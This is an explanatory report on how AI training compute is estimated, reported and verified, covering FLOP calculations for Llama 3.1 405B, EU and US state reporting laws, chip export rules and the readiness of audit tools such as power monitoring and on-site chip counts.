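# Reporting and auditing AI training compute when the ability to verify it changes

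## What does it mean to report, audit and verify training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and several months.

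Some governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26. The duty often includes a report, which is a developer's or data center operator's own statement about its compute. A state's statement is called a declaration. In an audit, someone other than the report's author checks it using records, interviews or technical tests. An audit is called an inspection if the auditor also gets physical or direct technical access to the site or its chips. Verification is the broadest term and covers every means by which an outside party gains justified confidence that a report is correct and complete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

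### Why regulators count operations

Training compute can be estimated earlier than other measures regulators could use, such as a model's number of users or its scores in tests of dangerous skills. A developer decides the size of the model and the amount of data before training begins, and those two figures give a fair estimate of how many operations training will take. A duty based on compute can therefore apply before the model exists, while capability tests need a model to test and user numbers are available only after release.

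Large training runs also need large physical sites. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its 2024 Llama 3 family, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips rated at 700 watts each, or about 11.5 megawatts for the chips alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, describes swings of tens of megawatts in a data center's power draw when all the chips pause or start together. Data and algorithms are far easier to copy and hide. Chip supply is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call optimistic.

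The main argument, though, is that compute tracks capability, which it does only loosely. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which more training compute lowers a model's loss (its error in prediction). Lower loss tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Some dangerous models are small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of toxic candidate molecules in under six hours when its users set it to look for them. Cheap improvements after the main training run can also raise capability as much as multiplying the training compute by five or even twenty would. Both papers therefore propose using the threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer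 examination, with later tests determining which safeguards they need.

### One model, counted two ways

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model and one based on the hardware. Llama 3.1 405B is a good worked example because Meta published the figures needed for both.

The first method needs the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out the correction. That gives a factor of six. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

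6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total.

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, a GPU-hour being one chip at work for one hour. That is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA states a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for the H100 in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta quotes its utilization. Utilization ran from 38 to 43 percent in different stages of the run. Taking 41 percent:

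(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 19 percent above the first. Across the whole range of utilization the gap runs from about 10 to 25 percent.

Much of the gap between the two estimates may have ordinary causes. The factor of six leaves out some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another. NVIDIA's benchmark for this model uses a figure of 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of what appears to be 8,192 tokens, about 9 percent more than the 1.99 × 10^16 that the rule of thumb gives. On the hardware side, Meta claims an effective training time "higher than 90%", so interruptions and restarts took up to a tenth of the elapsed time (the team logged 466 interruptions in 54 days). Adding 9 percent to the first estimate and subtracting a full tenth from the second gives about 4.1 and 4.0 × 10^25 operations. The inputs are too uncertain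 to support such close agreement, since the GPU-hours may also include work after the main run.

The difference has no legal effect for Llama, because both totals are well above the 10^25 threshold and well below the 10^26 threshold. It would matter for a model near a threshold, since a total of 9 × 10^24 by the first method could come to 1.07 × 10^25 by the second.

Both methods rely on inputs that can be badly wrong. The first needs a parameter count, which is a problem for "mixture-of-experts" models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only these active parameters. The second method needs the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. An H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit format, and an auditor who assumes the wrong format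 is off by a factor of two. The second method also needs the utilization, which is even less certain. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's paper that follows the hardware method in the EU's guidelines, uses values measured on its smaller model to inform the estimates for the larger one. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a language-model project based on synthetic data (text written by other models), assumes 20 percent because the team did not track utilization for every job.

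### What belongs in the count

A harder dispute is over which computation to count. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on efficient training, lists three compute totals for the same finished model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model was trained with distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The first total is 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding forward passes (runs of a model that only produce predictions) raises it to 2.46 × 10^24, and adding the teacher model as well raises it to 5.80 × 10^24, more than four times the first figure.

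Failed and exploratory runs raise the same problem, and their share varies too much for a fixed correction. The project in *It's All Training* used 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final body of synthetic text and the rest was exploratory. That total excludes the team's calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for part of its training material. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that failed runs, calibration and pilots took about 1,000 of the 48,000 GPU-hours in its original study, or 2 percent. It separately lists about 3,500 additional hours for data synthesis.

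Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for settling such questions:

1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spends on the project. This takes in discarded branches, synthetic data and the training of a teacher model.
2. Leave out what others spent on open resources that already existed and that the developer got for free. Records of that spending are poor, and the resources are open to everyone anyway. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and start the count again from zero.
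3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the data, so that the count does not discourage it. The developer has to show that the work did not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, for example when a developer pays to query another company's closed model.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.
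6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which triggers the duty. Data from human writers is expensive and needs no compute, while machine-made data is cheap and needs a lot, so a developer facing one threshold could shift spending from one kind to the other.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

The first rule matters most. Casper and colleagues support it with the case of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported direct development cost below $6 million. They say that V3 gained much of its ability through distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the figure left out R1's development. They also criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for guidelines that exclude discarded branches and count only end-to-end training. A developer that wanted to report less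 compute would move its work into whichever category was exempt.

Heim and Koessler disagree and would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of general data. They argue that the scaling laws describe only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, usually added about 1 percent to that compute. The largest addition they knew of was about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. Many outside firms also fine-tune a model after its release, so a wider count would require each of them to measure compute again.

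The last of these points remains strong, but it concerns outside firms and has little bearing on what the original developer does before release. The percentages describe models up to 2024 and may not hold for later ones. *Thomson*, for example, reports its reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) stage by stage, including 32 chips used only to score answers. Casper and colleagues offer no rule for a new model built on one that has already passed a threshold, and they admit that basic research will remain a gray area. An itemized report eases the disagreement because a regulator can add up the items either way.

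### Correct and complete

An audit has to settle whether a report is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Evidence for one can be worthless for the other. Take Llama again. Divide 30.84 million GPU-hours by 16,384 chips and the run comes to 78 days at full scale, a figure that an auditor could hold against job logs and electricity records. If everything matched, the report of that run would be correct. But the cluster contained about 24,000 chips, and the run used at most 16,000 or so of them. No amount of checking the reported run would tell the auditor what the remaining 8,000 were doing. (Meta had no duty to publish that, and nothing suggests that it hid anything.)

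To test whether a report is complete, the auditor has to start from the chips. Compute accounting means matching all reported workloads against the full capacity of a set of chips to check that no large use is missing. It covers only the chips that the auditor knows about. An audit limited to the report cannot detect undeclared compute, which means chips or workloads that the developer left out.

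The audit rate, *a*, is one measure of how well a system of audits performs. It is the probability that a given report or site is audited in a given period. A regulator that receives 40 reports a year and audits 10 of them at random has an audit rate of 0.25.

The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that an audit finds a violation when one exists. Suppose a regulator tests its auditors with 20 trial reports that understate the total, and they catch 14. Then *d* is 0.7, but only for understated totals. If the same auditors work only from reports, their *d* is zero for a data center that no report mentions, so a value of *d* means little without the type of violation it applies to.

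The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that an audit of an honest report finds a violation. Auditors who object to 3 of 100 honest reports have an *f* of 0.03. For example, an auditor who treated any gap above 10 percent between the two methods' Llama estimates as a violation would have wrongly objected to Meta's figures. A wider tolerance lowers *f*, but it also lowers *d* because the audit misses more real understatements.

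Timeliness depends on the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response comes too late. If the purpose is to stop an unreported 78-day training run before it ends, a yearly audit will usually miss the window, however thorough it is. A monthly check that detected the run would leave at least 47 days to act.

These values change over time. Verification improves when a new tool raises *d*, lowers *f* or gives an earlier warning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting power meters that operators could add to existing hardware. It also reports expert estimates of what it would take to develop verification that is built into the hardware and good enough for use between states. These range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

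Verifying training compute becomes harder when the tools for it don't keep up with changes in training. Better chips and algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations or on a smaller site, which makes the training run easier to miss.

The ability to verify training compute can also lapse, meaning that a check a rule relies on becomes unavailable for technical, legal or political reasons. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on taking office, the requirement to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP lost its legal basis, though neither the chips nor the means of checking them had changed.

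## What must developers report today, and who checks it?

No US federal rule has required developers to report their training compute since the 2023 order was revoked. The duties that exist in December 2026 come from the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois). All four laws use a compute threshold to define which models they cover, but only the EU requires developers to report the amount of compute. The states require safety documents, but developers do not have to tell them how far a model exceeds 10^26 operations.

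The laws also differ widely in how much access they give outsiders. California and New York rely on what the developer discloses. From 2028, Illinois will require an audit by an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information and test the model.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Who may check | Maximum fine |
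|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (model duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | 10^25 FLOP | Compute estimate and method, within two weeks; technical records on request | European Commission | The Commission, through information requests and model tests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 operations | Safety framework, report on each new model, risk assessments, incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No audit duty | $1 million per violation |
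| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No audit duty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | 10^26 operations | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit report | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | An independent auditor hired by the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

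In New York and Illinois most of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### A compute figure for Brussels

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and calls it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The model's provider, the company that places it on the EU market under its own name, has extra duties such as safety tests and incident reports. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must first notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

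That last condition can make the notice due before training starts. Companies book compute for a large run well ahead, so the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), expects them to estimate the total before they start. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the compute it actually uses, because later fine-tuning can take the model over the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the total in FLOP to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number. For a run as long as Llama 3.1 405B's 78 days, a notice two weeks after the start would come about nine weeks before the end.

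The Commission counts more compute than Heim and Koessler, who would count only pre-training, but less than Casper and colleagues, who would count almost everything. Its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not public, even the data that is discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. Providers may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments whose results they threw away, and training a teacher model used for distillation.

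The Commission's rule would probably give Gemma 3 12B a total of 2.46 × 10^24 FLOP, the middle figure in a range from 1.34 to 5.80 × 10^24 that depends on what is counted. Leaving out the teacher also means that a developer could keep a very large one in-house and sell only the smaller model distilled from it. Whether the teacher would need its own notification depends on what "placing on the market" means. The European Commission includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, which may well cover a teacher model, though that is not obvious.

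Providers may use either of the two standard methods. The estimate should, in their best judgment, be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The two estimates for Llama, 19 percent apart, fit inside that margin. The margin is generous near the threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sends no notification may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, and a model with a true total just under 1.3 × 10^25 could stay below the threshold on an estimate the Commission would accept. The provider must document its assumptions, but the Commission has little reason to ask for them if it receives no notification.

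Under the guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its number format, so developers must count 8-bit operations in full. An outside firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The threshold largely addresses Heim and Koessler's concern that counting compute broadly would burden every firm that adapts a model.

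Every provider of a systemic-risk model must also keep technical documentation, including the computational resources and energy the model used, and hand it over on request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations. It can request information, evaluate a model, require changes to it or its recall from the market, and fine the provider. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the provider.

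These rights of access make it seriously risky for a company to lie in its notification, but they are better suited to checking capability than compute. Tests of a finished model do not by themselves show how many operations went into it, and the European Commission does not list entry to a data center among its powers. Officials would therefore have to rely on documents to check the compute figure. They could compare the model-based and hardware-based estimates and ask about any large gap, but they would not see a workload that the provider had left out of both.

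Providers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's duties, can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code. Those that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models. In effect, the Commission has announced a higher audit rate for non-signatories but hasn't said how much higher.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

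### Thresholds without figures in the states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the law's threshold as more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The definition does not mention synthetic data, which the EU counts, so a model close to 10^26 could have different totals under EU and California law.

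Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its written procedure for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and post a report before making a new frontier model available to others. It must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law's threshold may miss some dangerous models. The Legislature accepted in its findings in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law.

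New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive developers' reports. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

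Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The public report on a new model covers matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither document has to include a compute figure. The office may add to the required information by regulation, so New York could start requiring a compute figure without a new statute.

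Each developer calculates its own training compute to find out whether the law applies. If the result is 9 × 10^25 operations, it files nothing. The New York and Illinois acts give officials no right to read training logs or enter a data center. Their ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework, and it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

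This matters mainly for developers that are close to the threshold or that nobody has heard of, since nobody doubts that the largest companies are above it. For those developers, the state would depend on rumor, outside estimates or an employee who speaks up. Illinois and California protect whistleblowers, while New York's act does not. But the Illinois act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster and knows the real number of GPU-hours may fall outside that definition and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

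The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $3 million, the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, in about 48 minutes. The EU's 3 percent fine, applied to revenue from those six months alone, would be $489 million. A developer with a frontier model and less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents in New York and Illinois, but the clauses that set the $1 million and $3 million fines name only large developers.

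### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Latham & Watkins (2026) find no equivalent in California or New York. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

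The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives this auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer may still require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

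The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper notes that no provision gives either an explicit right to the full report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

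This audit requirement is the strongest outside check in any of the three state laws, but it covers the developer's conduct under its safety framework and involves compute only indirectly. The duties apply to frontier models, so an auditor could argue that training records are reasonably necessary to establish which models qualify. The Illinois General Assembly left that question open. An auditor who accepts the developer's own list of frontier models will not notice if one is missing. No one knows how many violations these audits would catch, since the first are more than a year away.

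### Voluntary audits and pending bills in Washington

At the federal level, companies have so far made only a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. In it, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States criticizes the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official argues that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a commitment. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable,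 monitorable and enforceable.

It now includes dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that, before the end of 2026, each company would hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to oversee the safety of its models (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, the companies are also to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

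If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. An Illinois auditor has a statutory right to the developer's materials and must produce a report that is partly public, but under the Accord, an auditor's access depends on what each company agrees with the firm it hires. The terms CNA reports include no compute figure and no penalty for a missed date.

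Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act that would go further. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would have to hire for their audits. Auditors would risk losing their licenses if they were lenient, a penalty that Illinois's act does not provide for. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system is feasible. A federal law could also replace part of the state regime, because Illinois will accept compliance with designated federal rules if they require audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

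In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The disclosures would cover a use of compute that the thresholds may miss. When a company runs an existing model to write code or design experiments for the next one, the operations used are not clearly part of any model's training total.

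### Renting chips from abroad

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a legally binding rule on remote access to advanced chips. Remote access usually means renting time on chips in someone else's data center. US rules already restricted the export of such chips to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it was less clear how the rules applied when a Chinese company used the same chips in a third country.

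The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides computing power above a set limit to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country on a restricted list. The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". To calculate this, BIS multiplies each chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format, then adds up the results for all the chips. For an H100 the product is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

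That is a low limit next to the thresholds for models. At the 41 percent utilization assumed earlier for Llama, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and about ten years to reach 10^26. The limit applies to capacity, largely regardless of how the customer uses it, so a company that rents the chips to serve its users counts the same as one that trains a model. The one exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, and the exporter has to report those to BIS. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked and work as a single pool, so splitting chips between them does not keep a customer under the limit.

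Enforcement depends on the exporter, which must obtain information about the foreign data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission has nothing to examine if a developer sends no notification. The export license requirement can also apply to the data center operator, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

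The data center still supplies the answers about its own customers, and the company collecting them wants to make a sale. Holland & Knight reads the rule as also covering a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. To answer accurately, an operator would have to know who the model is for, and usually only the customer can provide that information. The Chip Security Act separately addresses where the chips physically are.

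BIS receives some reports directly. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license, but a recipient with US headquarters or a US parent is exempt if the supplier sends BIS detailed product information every month. BIS could use these reports to keep a running record of where new hardware goes. That record would be a starting point for compute accounting, but it would not show what the chips are used for.

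It is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress did not pass it.

### Compute in a stock market filing

Some of the most detailed figures on a developer's compute come from filings required by securities law rather than AI regulation. A company that wants to offer shares to the US public must file a registration statement (an S-1), and investors can sue over material misstatements in it. Outside accountants audit the annual accounts, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to get the spending figures in its S-1 right.

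| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The two estimates are Tom's Hardware's own. They imply that training, research and internal use took about two thirds of compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from about half in the same period of 2025. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, according to the filing, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Tom's Hardware puts the total for all the deals named in the filing, including some signed since then, at roughly $800 billion, but that sum mixes fixed minimums with upper limits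 and estimates.

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $5.93 billion would buy roughly 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 85 times the legal threshold in the three states. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because prices have changed since 2024 and Anthropic does not disclose how much it uses of each of its four types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs). Part of the money also paid for running Claude inside the company.

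The main weakness for a regulator is that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and serving customers. The company treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Nobody could tell from these figures whether it trained one very large model in those six months or ten smaller ones.

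## How well can training compute be verified now?

An auditor with a developer's full cooperation could check a declared training run fairly closely today. Confirming that the developer has left nothing out is much harder, and no available tool can do that if a company or state is determined to hide something. The tools that are ready measure chips, hours and electricity, while those that would show what the chips computed without relying on their owner's word are mostly still in research.

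*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, divides the problem into four claims. The paper is about agreements between states, but the claims fit a domestic reporting rule just as well. To trust that a report is correct, a verifier has to know that the developer did the declared work as described and that this work follows the rule. To trust that it is complete, the verifier has to know that the declared data centers did no other large work and that the declarations omit no large data center or scattered stock of chips. Checking declared work against a compute rule is mostly arithmetic, because an accurate description of a training run includes the size of the model and the amount of data.

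Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part. Suppose a regime has a 0.9 probability of detecting a false account of a training run, 0.8 for an undeclared run in a known data center, and 0.3 for a run in a hidden data center. A careful violator will choose the hidden data center, so the regime's detection probability is 0.3, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change it. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden data centers, also with a probability of 0.3, would raise the probability of detecting a run in one to 0.51.

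The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation. A violator could spread small violations over several parts of the regime, which might make the chance of detection higher or lower than 0.3. The least-watched route may also be the most expensive. A secret data center costs far more than a false log entry, so some violators would accept a higher risk of detection to save money. The argument still gives a regulator good reason to check which of the four claims each tool supports before paying to improve it.

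Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The readiness column below mostly follows those ratings. The information on interviews and satellites comes from Baker and colleagues.

| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and interviews | Whether the reported figures fit together | Ready | Documents and private conversations with staff |
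| Cloud usage data | Chip-hours used by each customer | Ready within one provider | The provider's billing and hardware data |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how hard a site's chips are working | Ready for coarse estimates | Meters or utility records |
| On-site chip counts | The most compute a site could supply | Ready | Entry to the data center |
| Location verification | How far a chip can be from a known server | Demonstrated, close to ready | Software on the chip and a network connection |
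| Satellite images | Large sites that nobody declared | Available as a supplement | None from the owner |
| Recomputing samples | Whether declared work happened as described | Needs research | Model weights, data, code and a computer that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | What a chip ran | Limited versions on sale, research needed for large runs | Suitable chips with trustworthy software |

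### Records and the people who keep them

The simplest check uses records the developer already has: job logs, GPU-hours, invoices and electricity bills. Bills and invoices are especially useful because another company holds a copy. But an auditor can use these records only to check whether the developer's account is consistent, not to find a workload that appears in none of them.

Employees may know about such a workload. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs and interviews as two separate layers of verification that could each help with all four claims. Both have precedents and need little new technology. It is unclear how much they would catch, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 engineers knew, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of speaking up, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one would.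 With five engineers, it would be about 10 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates these chances, because people in one company share an employer, own shares in it and often have similar opinions.

Interviews work only if staff can talk without their managers present and without fear for their jobs. Whistleblower protection in New York and Illinois has gaps, so better laws would help interviews and whistleblowing more than better technology would.

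Between states, intelligence agencies add another layer. They can work without the other side's consent, but third parties have trouble checking what they find.

### What cloud providers already know

Companies that rent out chips record how many chips each customer uses, of what type, for how long and how they are connected, because they need this information for billing and fraud detection. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. At the 41 percent utilization assumed for Llama, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, so a warning at half of a 10^25 FLOP threshold would come at about 3.4 million GPU-hours.

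The provider can also try to work out what kind of job is running. Researchers have trained classifiers on signals such as power use, network traffic and the activity of the chips' cores. According to Ansari, these classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a job is spread over several providers.

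A cloud provider's usage data is strongest as evidence when a developer rents all its chips from that provider. The provider has no data on chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere. Meta, for example, trained Llama in its own data centers. To cover those cases, a regulator would have to collect records from every provider, match customers' identities across them, and obtain the same data from developers that run their own clusters.

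### Electricity as a clue

Large training runs use a lot of power for weeks, and data centers already meter it. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B could draw about 77 times as much power.

Auditors can check a reported compute total against electricity use. At 700 watts per chip, Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours come to at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. If the chips' meters had recorded only 5 gigawatt-hours, an auditor would doubt the reported GPU-hours. A reading of 60 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the cluster had also done other work.

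The power reading would not show what the computer was running. Climate models, molecular simulations and financial models can also keep a large computer busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study that gives the false-alarm rate, *f*, for detecting training from power use, so *f* is unknown. That is a serious problem for a regulator, because if a monthly power check wrongly flagged 2 percent of 500 honest sites, inspectors would have ten false leads a month, and at 20 percent they would have a hundred. The probability of detecting training is just as uncertain when an operator is trying to avoid notice.

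Baker and colleagues would go further and put analog sensors, such as power meters, inside the data center. The verifier would work out how much power each declared job should have used and compare the total with the measurements. This could work with existing chips, but engineers still have to design or choose the sensors, protect them from tampering and learn to predict each job's power use accurately. Small undeclared workloads could still go undetected if their power use fell within the margin of error.

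### Counting chips on site

An inspector who knows the number and speed of a data center's chips can calculate the most compute it could have supplied. Inspectors would visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start doing this immediately.

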